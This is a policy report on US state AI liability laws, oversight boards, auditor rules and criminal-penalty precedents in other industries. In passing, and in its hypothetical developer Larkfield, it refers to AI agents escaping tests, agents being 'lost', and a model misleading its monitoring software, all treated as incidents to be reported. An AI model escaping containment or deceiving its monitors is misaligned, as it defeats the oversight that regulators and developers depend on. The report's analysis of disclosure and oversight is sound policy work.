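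There is no clear evidence that SB 1493 became law. In 2026 Tennessee enacted a much milder AI law, SB 1580, which bans companies from advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional. It carries civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, according to Mondaq's *Tennessee Joins States Regulating Use Of AI In Mental Health*. In March 2026, Florida increased the criminal penalty for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The cases Uthmeier's office cites are against people accused of possessing such material, not companies that train models.

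In September Uthmeier proposed a law covering any business with "practical control" over the design, training, deployment or safety settings of an AI product that takes part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Sanctions would include fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of business in Florida. Uthmeier acknowledged that the state "can't lock up a company behind bars" and said his office was looking at how much executives knew, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

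The proposal had no bill text when he announced it, and the legislature's next regular session starts in March 2027. According to Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, the proposal doesn't specify the legal standard or what counts as participating in a crime. These details matter more than the list of sanctions. If control alone were enough, a developer could be guilty whenever a criminal got a useful answer from its chatbot, however good its safeguards. If the state had to prove that managers knowingly ignored the danger, the law would add much less to existing crimes of recklessness.

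Uthmeier's request for a new law also suggests he has doubts about using existing law. A new statute could not apply to the university shooting, because the Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws.

### Should developers face prosecution?

The moral argument for prosecution is that a fine can look like the price of breaking the law. If Larkfield pays a $1 million fine for cancelling its tests, the public may conclude that it bought permission to do so. Dan Kahan argued in *Social Meaning and the Economic Analysis of Crime* (1998) that punishment expresses condemnation as well as deterring crime, and that people care about both. On this view, a company that knowingly endangers thousands of people deserves a conviction even if a large enough civil penalty would deter it just as well.

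One practical argument for prosecuting individuals is that the threat of prison may deter managers whose bonuses depend on an early launch. A company can often reimburse their legal costs or buy insurance for them, but it cannot go to prison in their place. Food and drug law allows prosecutors to convict some executives without proving that they knew about the violation.

Opponents reply that condemnation only makes sense when somebody is to blame. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), by Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend, recommends that operators of self-driving cars be criminally liable for negligence only if they failed to take reasonable measures to control the risk. The same limit would protect an AI developer whose system caused unexpected harm despite careful testing, but not the manager who cancelled Larkfield's tests.

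Blame is also hard to assign fairly in a large organisation. Hundreds of people may work on a model, and the easiest one to prosecute could be the engineer who put a worry in writing rather than the executive who ignored it. Prosecuting the company avoids this unfairness, but a company cannot go to prison, so its punishment is mostly financial and reputational. Vikramaditya Khanna, a law professor, concluded in *Corporate Criminal Liability* (1996) that civil liability could by then do most of what corporate criminal liability is supposed to do. For AI developers, civil liability could do this only if legislators set penalties much higher than the present caps.

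### Would prosecution discourage disclosure?

The most serious practical objection to corporate criminal liability is that companies may stop looking for evidence that prosecutors could use. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) analyses this problem. When a company is automatically liable for its employees' crimes, spending on detection prevents some crimes but also reveals others to the authorities, so the company may choose to detect less.

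The same thing can happen with AI incidents. Suppose Larkfield's agents escape ten times a year, the state finds out about one escape in ten, and each one it discovers costs the company $20 million. Larkfield expects to pay $20 million a year. A monitoring system would cut escapes to six, but the company would have a record of all six and would have to report them, so it would pay $120 million. The public would be safer with the monitoring, but Larkfield would be $100 million worse off.

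If the state charged Larkfield only $2 million for an escape that the company found and reported promptly, Larkfield would pay $12 million with monitoring and $20 million without it. Monitoring would be worth buying if it cost less than $8 million a year. Large civil penalties create the same problem as criminal fines, so reducing the charge for prompt reporting makes sense for both.

The threat of prison makes the problem worse because it gives employees a reason to stay quiet, and they, unlike the company, have a constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves. After an accident, the engineers who understand it best might follow their lawyers' advice and say nothing, even if the company wants to publish a full account. The state would then lose the information it needs to prevent the next accident.

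Supporters of prosecution can point out that hiding an incident looks like guilt when the incident comes out. The Justice Department also has a policy of declining to prosecute many companies that report their own crimes, cooperate and fix the problem. But state prosecutors do not have to follow that policy, and it protects individual employees less than companies.

OpenAI will be an early test of how strong the effect is. On September 16, it published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Within about two months, California had sued OpenAI using the company's own count of lost agents, and Arizona had opened a criminal investigation. If OpenAI's disclosures become rarer or vaguer, fear of prosecution would be a plausible explanation, though the civil suits could also explain the change.

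Legislators could avoid much of the conflict by making it a crime for a manager to knowingly hide a serious incident, and by preventing prosecutors from using a prompt and honest report against the people who wrote it. Larkfield's engineers would then be safer reporting an escape than hiding it. The protection would have to exclude deliberate crimes, or an engineer who used a model to rob a bank could avoid punishment by reporting the robbery first.

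## Who sits on AI oversight bodies, and does their composition matter?

State law determines who reads an engineer's report of an escaped model, and that person needs to be competent to understand it. Oversight bodies may also decide which developers the law covers, which auditors may inspect them and what counts as adequate safety work. The people who make these decisions have their own interests. Open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify their models, may want the law to cover fewer models, while safety researchers may want it to cover more. Auditing companies profit from the audits the law requires.

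Under SB 1047, Larkfield would have faced a penalty of up to $40 million for a first violation, but only because its model used more than 10^26 computing operations. The final bill let the state update that threshold every year. If Larkfield's model had used 3 × 10^26 operations and the state had raised the threshold to 10^27, its maximum penalty would have been zero. A vote to change a technical definition can therefore weaken deterrence as much as a vote to abolish the penalty.

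### SB 1047's division and board

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division inside California's Department of Technology, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The division would have reviewed developers' certificates, advised the attorney general on possible violations, accredited private certifiers and drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model. Its strongest power would have been issuing guidance, because a developer that could not certify its model as safe before training would have had to implement all of it.

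In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the division more power and put a board above it. The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that the division would now set the computing thresholds and accredit the auditors whom every covered developer had to hire, so it would decide whom the law covered and how strictly it applied. The committee hoped that a five-member Board of Frontier Models with "various perspectives" would keep the division's work fair. It also limited the division's discretion by letting only legislators change the rule that a newly trained model had to cost more than $100 million in computing power.

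The August amendments abolished the division but kept the board and enlarged it to nine seats. The California Legislature's enrolled version distributed them as follows:

- The governor would appoint five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
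- The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics with expertise in AI.
- The Senate Rules Committee would appoint two members, with no required background.

The industry and open-source seats made up 40% of the June board but only 22% of the August one. If the board decided by simple majority, those two members would have needed one ally in June and three in August. On the August board, the three safety and security experts, who had no reserved seats in June, would have needed two allies, and the governor's five appointees could have outvoted everyone else.

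The larger board had narrower powers. The Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the governor's administration, would have drafted the thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance, subject to the board's approval. The audit rules and safety guidance also had to be consistent with guidance from two federal bodies, which gave the federal government some influence over them. The board had no role in enforcement, since developers would have sent their reports to the attorney general.

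Members could not have a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. That rule would have made the industry seat hard to fill. An engineer with shares in Larkfield could not have taken it, so the governor would have had to choose somebody from a company too small for the law to cover, or a former employee who had sold their shares. A safety expert who owned part of an auditing company might also have been ineligible, because the board approved the rules for auditors.

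### California's privacy agency as a precedent

Several of these rules closely resemble those for the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created through Proposition 24 in 2020. Both sets require members to stay free of outside influence and not to take instructions from anyone. Both also let the official who appointed a member remove that member at any time, which makes the ban on instructions harder to rely on.

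The privacy agency has a five-member board. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, while the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Members should have expertise in privacy, technology and consumer rights, but no group has a reserved seat. For a year after leaving, a member cannot take a job with a business that recently faced enforcement under the privacy law. For two years, a former member cannot accept payment to represent anyone before the agency. SB 1047 had no equivalent restrictions, so a member of its Board of Frontier Models could have joined a developer immediately after leaving, subject to the state's general limits on lobbying.

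The privacy agency is also more powerful than the AI board would have been. It writes binding rules and can fine companies itself, and Proposition 24 guarantees it $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation.

The California Privacy Protection Agency has fined companies, including Honda, but has been slow to write rules. State law required the first set by July 2022, but they took effect in March 2023. Its rules on automated decisions, the ones most relevant to AI, did not receive final approval until September 2025.

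The board has no industry seats, but it still narrowed those rules after industry objected. In November 2024 it voted 4 to 1 to begin the formal process. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who had financed Proposition 24, dissented because he thought the draft was too broad. Business groups and legislators also objected, and Governor Newsom urged the agency to narrow it. The board unanimously approved a narrower version in July 2025. The votes alone are not enough to tell whether this was capture, as critics can argue, or the correction of a mistake, as supporters can. But the appointment rules were the same at both votes, so outside pressure may have mattered as much as who was entitled to a seat.

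### States that chose an office instead

SB 53 has no equivalent of the Board of Frontier Models. Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the main definitions each year starting in 2027, and the Legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

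This makes the threshold harder to change quietly, because a developer would have to persuade a majority in both chambers rather than a few board members. It also makes the threshold harder to update, because opponents only have to stop a bill. Nobody in the system has the sole job of understanding frontier AI, so an emergency official may not recognise the significance of a report that a model misled its monitoring software.

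New York put its AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office reports to the department's superintendent and can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* from IRMI, an insurance reference publisher. The governor appoints the superintendent with the Senate's consent. The office can accept federal standards in place of the state's own incident reporting rules, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster says both developers and the public will be able to report incidents to the office.

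No group has a vote in this structure, so its composition depends on whom the department hires. Bank supervisors know how to examine secretive companies and protect confidential information, but few of them have tested an AI model. Large developers must pay a share of the office's costs, which the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* calls a "pro rata assessment". Because the charge is compulsory, a developer can't capture the office by threatening not to pay. The governor has more influence over the office than any developer does.

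Texas created a seven-member AI council to advise legislators and agencies, but the Texas act forbids it to issue binding rules or override another agency. The governor appoints three members, the lieutenant governor two and the speaker of the House two. Members must be Texas residents with expertise in a field such as AI, data privacy, ethics or risk management. The council advises on matters including laws that impede innovation and a programme that lets approved companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without certain licences. The act also asks it to look for regulatory capture, including undue influence by technology companies.

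### Auditors and verifiers

A state can also leave much of the inspection to private auditors, as Illinois does most directly through its annual audits. Because these auditors become part of the oversight system, the rules on who can be one matter as much as the rules on who can sit on a board.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and after that unregistered people cannot sell audits covered by the act, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

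Legislators weakened one of AB 1405's protections against conflicts of interest. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final act bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor can finish a favourable report on a company and apply for a job there the next day. The act still prohibits audits by anyone whose relationship with the company would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor's hope of being hired might count as such a relationship, if someone could prove it.

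The register may also favour large firms. The Government Operations Agency estimated that running an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fees had to cover the lower figure and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 a year. A global accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit that tests models might not.

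SB 813, the other bill, creates a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations", auditors whom the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risk. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

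A later version replaced this with a state commission. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California among the opponents. By July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described a seven-member commission that would write standards for AI audits. Two seats would go to AI businesses, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. An AI safety academic, a civil society representative and a worker representative would each hold one. The attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board, or their designees, would hold the other two.

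The final act dropped the commission. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) instead requires the Government Operations Agency to set the criteria by January 2028, with help from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer and labour groups lost their guaranteed places, since the agency only has to consult them "as appropriate". The working groups advise but have no vote, so losing a place on them matters less than losing a seat on the commission would have.

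Developers do not have to use a verifier, and an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle the case. A company can pay its verifier market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. That rule prevents the crudest form of bias, but a company that dislikes a report can still hire a different verifier the next year.

An experiment in India suggests that how overseers are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants in Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other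 inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

The risk from an AI model is harder to measure than pollution, so rechecking would be harder too. But a state could still assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, as New York already pays for its office. Neither of California's acts does this.

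| | SB 1047 board, June 2024 | SB 1047 board, August 2024 | SB 813 commission, July 2026 | Texas council | California privacy agency board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became law? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seats | 5 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Seats the governor fills | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Seats reserved for AI businesses or open-source developers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Main power | Supervise the division | Approve thresholds, audit rules and guidance | Write audit standards | Advise | Write rules and fine companies |

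### Capture or expertise

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave the classic explanation. A favourable rule may be worth millions to each company in an industry while costing each member of the public very little, so the companies have a much stronger reason to lobby. Stigler also pointed out that an industry may want more regulation if it keeps competitors out. A captured AI regulator might therefore raise the thresholds, or approve audit rules so expensive that only the largest developers could afford them.

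North Carolina's dental board illustrates the second danger. Practising dentists held six of its eight seats. When non-dentists began offering cheaper teeth whitening, the board sent them letters ordering them to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by active members of the market it regulates is immune from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. None of the proposed AI boards gave industry a majority, so this ruling would probably not have affected them.

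James Kwak, a law professor, argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that even without lobbying or self-interest, regulators can absorb an industry's view of the world because they share its background, admire its people or talk to them constantly. This may be the harder problem for AI, because many safety researchers have worked at the companies they would oversee and have friends there. Reserving a seat for a safety expert does not guarantee independence, but it does bring in somebody who worries about the risk.

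The argument for including industry insiders on oversight boards is that they know things outsiders don't. Much of what is known about testing frontier models comes from the few companies that build them, and state agencies cannot match those companies' salaries. A board without that knowledge might set a threshold that makes no technical sense, or accept a meaningless test because the report looked professional. It would also depend on developers for explanations, which is another way it could be captured.

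States can draw on industry engineers' knowledge without giving them a vote by seating them on an advisory group, as SB 813 will, while officials make the decisions. SB 813 also requires the engineers to come from competing companies. Competitors can challenge each other's claims about what is feasible, though they may still agree whenever a weak standard would suit them all.

### Evidence from other regulators

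Drug regulation offers the most direct evidence on whether members' interests change their votes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seeks advice on new drugs from committees of outside experts, some of whom have received money from drug companies. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings and found that at least one member had disclosed a conflict in 73% of them. The link between conflicts and votes was weak, and removing the conflicted members would not have reversed the majority at any meeting the study analysed.

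Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined votes from 1997 to 2011 in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to support it, but members who also had ties to its competitors were not. This evidence suggests that an AI board risks more bias from a member who owns shares in one developer than from one who has consulted for five, and that SB 813's preference for competing companies is sensible.

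In banking, which agency does the supervising can matter more than individual supervisors' conflicts of interest. State and federal supervisors in the United States take turns examining many of the same banks on a fixed schedule, so these banks cannot choose which one examines them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and that the states' leniency was associated with more bank failures. The paper attributed the gap partly to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. It found no support for the idea that state supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks.

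For AI, this suggests that a state with many AI companies may be lenient with them even if every official is honest, and that rules about officials' shares and future jobs would not prevent it. California's suit against OpenAI is a counterexample, but the attorney general who brought it is elected and does not depend on the governor for the job. New York's office might be tougher because the state has fewer developers' headquarters to protect.

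Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a future job makes officials more lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC enforcement lawyers who left to defend companies had generally been tougher while in office. Lawyers can show their skill to future employers by winning cases, while examiners can please them by approving their applications. AI auditors are more like the examiners, which is a reason to regret that AB 1405 lost its 12-month ban.

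### What a different board could change

An oversight body's composition would affect deterrence mainly by changing the chance of punishment, because expert staff are more likely to recognise a violation in a developer's reports. But even a guaranteed $1 million penalty would not deter Larkfield from cancelling its tests, so the staff's expertise would matter mainly when their findings led to bad publicity, a court order or a lawsuit under another statute.

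The effect on chilling could be larger, because a board that issues guidance can replace a vague standard with a clear one. This helps only if the guidance is roughly right. In the earlier testing example, the vague rule led Larkfield to test for three months, at a total cost to society of $54 million. A competent board would tell companies that two months was enough, which would cut the cost to $50 million. A board that was too cautious would demand three months and leave the cost at $54 million. A board that was too friendly to industry would accept one month, and the cost would rise to $55 million, slightly worse than with no guidance.

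This example shows how composition could matter, but nobody has measured whether it does in AI. The Board of Frontier Models never met, and New York's law is not yet in force. The studies of drug, banking, patent and pollution regulation cover agencies that had existed for years and oversaw many companies. An AI office will oversee only a handful, so one bad relationship or good hire could matter more than any rule about who gets a seat.

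It is equally uncertain how developers would react to the members of an oversight body. Larkfield might report incidents more freely to an office whose staff understood that escapes happen even in careful laboratories. It might report less if it thought a rival's engineer would see the details. SB 1047 avoided that problem by sending reports to the attorney general rather than the board, and New York avoids it by having no industry members.

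## What have criminal penalties done in other regulated industries?

Nobody has measured how AI developers would respond to the threat of prison, because none of the frontier AI laws creates a crime. But laws on finance, food, medicine and online services have carried prison terms for years. Although prosecutors have rarely used them, companies have changed their behaviour, sometimes as legislators hoped and sometimes by withdrawing lawful services.

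The table compares four sets of offences with the law under which a jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash.

| | Who can be guilty | State of mind | Maximum prison term | Known prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification, US, 2002 | Chief executives and chief financial officers | Knowledge that the report is deficient | 10 years, or 20 if wilful | Few; no official count known |
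| Responsible corporate officer doctrine, US food and drug law | Managers with authority to prevent or correct a violation | None | 1 year for a first offence | Few; no official count known |
| FOSTA, US, 2018 | People who own, manage or operate a website | Intent to promote or facilitate prostitution | 10 years, or 25 if aggravated | Two by March 2021 |
| Online Safety Act, UK, 2023 | Named senior managers and company officers | Usually a failure to take reasonable steps, or neglect | 2 years | None known by the end of 2025 |
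| Money transmission law, US, as applied to Tornado Cash | People who run the business, or conspire to | Knowledge that the money came from crime | 5 years | Storm's conviction, which he is contesting |

### Sworn accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that each quarterly and annual report fairly presents its finances. Signing is a crime only if the officer knows the report falls short. The penalty is up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful. The certification rule is the closest precedent for the perjury clause that California removed from SB 1047, because a named executive has to vouch for the company's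 work.

The best-known prosecution under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act failed. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion and testified against him. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' civil suit, which had a lower standard of proof, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The criminal charge was easier to prove against the finance officers because they had handled the false figures themselves.

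The certificates probably affect companies most through their internal paperwork. Many chief executives also ask the managers below them to sign certificates, so they have evidence of their own good faith. If Larkfield did this, its head of testing would have to state in writing that the promised outside tests took place. If the company had cancelled the tests, the head of testing would have to lie or refuse to sign, so the violation would be harder to hide even if no prosecutor ever read the certificate.

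Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, studied two ways companies flatter their profits. The first is to choose convenient accounting estimates, for example of how many customers will fail to pay. This became steadily more common from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, and then declined. The second is to change the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Companies did this more after the Act, and it does not make a certificate false. An AI developer could respond in the same way by promising easier tests and then truthfully certifying that it had run them.

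The study compares companies before and after the Act, so it cannot show that the threat of prison caused the improvement. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their financial controls, and the scandals made investors more suspicious.

In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the top officers of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the stock market hardly reacted to whether companies certified. Beverly Hirtle's *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2006) found that share prices rose when banks certified. Outsiders find it especially hard to judge a bank's loans, so they may learn more from a bank's certification. Outsiders also know little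 about unreleased AI models, so the banking result is encouraging for supporters of sworn safety statements. However, it measures investors' confidence, not whether the statements were true.

Opponents of the Act predicted that it would drive business abroad. In 2007 a report commissioned by New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer warned that the city could lose its place as the world's leading financial centre within a decade, and partly blamed Sarbanes-Oxley. Studies of foreign listings found a smaller effect. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2009), in *Has New York Become Less Competitive than London in Global Markets?*, found that changes in the kinds of companies seeking listings explained the decline in New York listings, and that listings on London's main market had fallen too. Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, found that large foreign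 companies chose between American and British exchanges much as they had before the Act, but small ones became less likely to choose Nasdaq over London's lightly regulated junior market.

The evidence that companies became more cautious is stronger. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones that the Act mostly did not cover. Relative to the others, the American companies cut research and capital spending and held more cash after 2002. This is close to the chilling effect that AI companies warn about. But the comparison captures the effect of the whole Act, including its expensive controls and its rules on boards, so it does not isolate the effect of the criminal penalty.

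Accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether a company's figures are right, and outside auditors check those figures. The main obstacle to copying Sarbanes-Oxley for AI is that AI safety has no equivalent for a statement about the likelihood of a disaster. A certificate that the company ran the tests it promised is much closer to an accounting statement, because records can prove it false.

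### Executives who did not know

American food and drug law allows prosecutors to convict an executive without proving intent, knowledge or negligence. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager is guilty if the company broke the law and the manager had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation but did not. A first offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison. Repeat offences and offences committed with intent to defraud can be felonies.

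The Supreme Court confirmed the doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, told Park by letter, and found more evidence of them when they returned. Park said he had asked the responsible managers to deal with it and could have done nothing more constructive. The Court upheld his conviction, for which he paid a $250 fine, $50 for each of five counts. It allowed a defence for executives who were powerless to prevent the violation.

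Later sentences have been heavier. Four executives of the medical device company Synthes went to prison for five to nine months after the company promoted a bone cement for spinal surgery that regulators had not approved, in effect testing it on patients without permission. Three patients died during surgery. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, were each sentenced to three months in prison for a 2010 salmonella outbreak with nearly 2,000 reported illnesses. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated, and an appeals court upheld their sentences in 2016.

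No government agency appears to publish a count of these prosecutions, and no study appears to have isolated their effect on food or drug safety. In 2007 three executives of the drug maker Purdue pleaded guilty under the doctrine over the marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. They paid a total of $34.5 million and avoided prison. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to federal felonies that covered conduct from 2007 onwards. This case can't show how other companies would have behaved without the doctrine, but it does show that convicting senior executives doesn't always stop a company from breaking the law.

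In theory, the doctrine should deter violations because prosecutors no longer have to prove knowledge, the hardest part of their case. Suppose a Larkfield manager would earn a $2 million bonus by launching early without the promised tests, and considers a conviction as bad as losing $20 million. If prosecutors must prove knowledge and have a 2% chance of succeeding, the expected cost of launching early is $400,000, so the manager does it. If they need only prove that the manager had authority over the tests, and their chance rises to 15%, the expected cost is $3 million, which is more than the bonus, so the manager waits.

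However, removing the need to prove knowledge also affects honest managers. The manager in the earlier example, who stood to earn only $100,000 from approving a launch, would have signed at a 0.1% chance of a mistaken prosecution but refused at 1%. Such a law could therefore raise the risk enough to change the decision.

Food executives can tolerate this risk because they usually know how to comply. A company can seal a warehouse against rats, and the Supreme Court could fairly expect Park to check whether his staff had done so. An AI developer may not know how to guarantee that a capable model will never escape from a test, so a similar crime covering every escape would punish managers even for escapes they did not know how to prevent. The doctrine would better suit duties entirely within the company's control, such as running a promised test or filing a report on time.

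Prosecutors' restraint makes the doctrine less harsh than it looks. The FDA's guidance says that knowledge of a violation is not required for prosecution but is relevant in deciding whether to recommend a case. State attorneys general would need similar guidance to make an AI law based on this doctrine predictable.

### The websites that closed after FOSTA

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which took effect on April 11, 2018, made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to 25 years if the operator also promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the site contributes to sex trafficking. FOSTA also narrowed Section 230, the federal law that usually protects websites from liability for what their users post.

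Websites reacted before anyone could be prosecuted. Congress passed the bill on March 21, and two days later the classified ads site Craigslist closed its American personals section. Fortune (2018) reported that the company said "any tool or service can be misused" and that it couldn't take the risk. Reddit removed several forums the same day, according to MediaPost's *Passage Of Sex-Trafficking Law Spurs Craigslist To Shutter Personal Ads*.

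Craigslist's decision makes economic sense even if the chance of prosecution was tiny, because its free personal ads earned little and a prosecution could have threatened the whole company. Users who met partners through the site lost a benefit they had never paid Craigslist for. AI developers might make the same choice about features that are useful to the public but unprofitable, such as free models for researchers or health advice for people who cannot pay. But the threat of prison may not explain the closures by itself, because FOSTA also exposed websites to civil suits and state prosecutions. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) also describes Craigslist's personals section as dominated by ads for commercial sex, so it was not an entirely innocent service.

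Prosecutors made little use of the new crime. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted at least 11 federal criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled such platforms. By March 2021 only one had included the aggravated FOSTA charge, according to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021). In an earlier case, the judge acquitted the defendant of the basic FOSTA charge before the jury could decide. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still new and that racketeering and money laundering charges already worked well. Prosecutors had used those older laws against Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex ads, which federal authorities seized five days before FOSTA took effect.

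The one aggravated case succeeded. Wilhan Martono registered domain names for several replacement sites within days of Backpage's seizure and ran the sites for two years, despite emails from law enforcement warning that traffickers were using them. He pleaded guilty in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $15 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *CityXGuide Owner Sentenced to 8+ Years in Prison* (2022). Prosecutors estimated he had made more than $21 million. FOSTA did not deter Martono, whose business depended on the illegal ads, although it frightened Craigslist, which had a large lawful business to protect.

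Zeng and colleagues compared 153 American cities during 2017 and 2018 to measure the effect of losing Backpage and Craigslist's personals, expecting any effect to be largest where people had relied heavily on them. They found no effect on prostitution arrests, recorded trafficking cases, killings of women or rapes. Commercial sex ads recovered to nearly their previous level within six months, and about 75% of the increase on the remaining sites went to sites outside American jurisdiction.

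This is the best-designed evidence on FOSTA, but it measures the effect of the closures, not of the criminal penalty. If the law affected every city equally, the comparison would miss that effect. The researchers also acknowledge that the trafficking data are incomplete.

The result contradicts the predictions of both supporters, who expected less trafficking, and opponents, who expected more violence. In *Erased*, a study led by sex workers, Blunt and Wolf report that the affected communities describe greater exposure to violence and the loss of tools they had used to stay safe. The study's participants may differ from other sex workers, but police figures on killings and rapes would miss threats, robberies and lost income, so the study and the police figures could both be partly right.

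Law enforcement lost information as well. FBI officials told GAO that Backpage had generally responded to legal requests, whereas getting evidence from foreign sites could take months or years. GAO warns that nobody can separate FOSTA's effects from those of the seizure, because the two events came so close together.

The same thing could happen in AI if a harsh law pushed users towards models from countries that ignore American subpoenas. States could then lose evidence such as OpenAI's own count of lost agents, which California used in its lawsuit. But a frontier developer needs large data centres, investors and business customers, so it cannot move abroad as easily as a classified ads site can. Openly downloadable models are a closer match, because users can switch to them without anyone's permission.

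Courts took five years to clarify what FOSTA prohibited. In *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. USA* (2023), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law and found it neither too broad nor too vague. The court read it narrowly, so that prosecutors must show an intent to aid and abet another person's prostitution, as law professor Eric Goldman explains on his blog (2023). Craigslist did not have that reading when it had to decide how to respond to the law in 2018. A Brookings article calls FOSTA a "cautionary tale" for later attempts to change Section 230. A legislature that wants to punish AI developers only for deliberate wrongdoing could avoid much of this problem by writing a similarly narrow intent requirement into the statute.

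### Named managers under the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media companies and other online services to protect users, especially children, from illegal and harmful content. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act also creates crimes, but most of a manager's criminal liability depends on a specific official demand.

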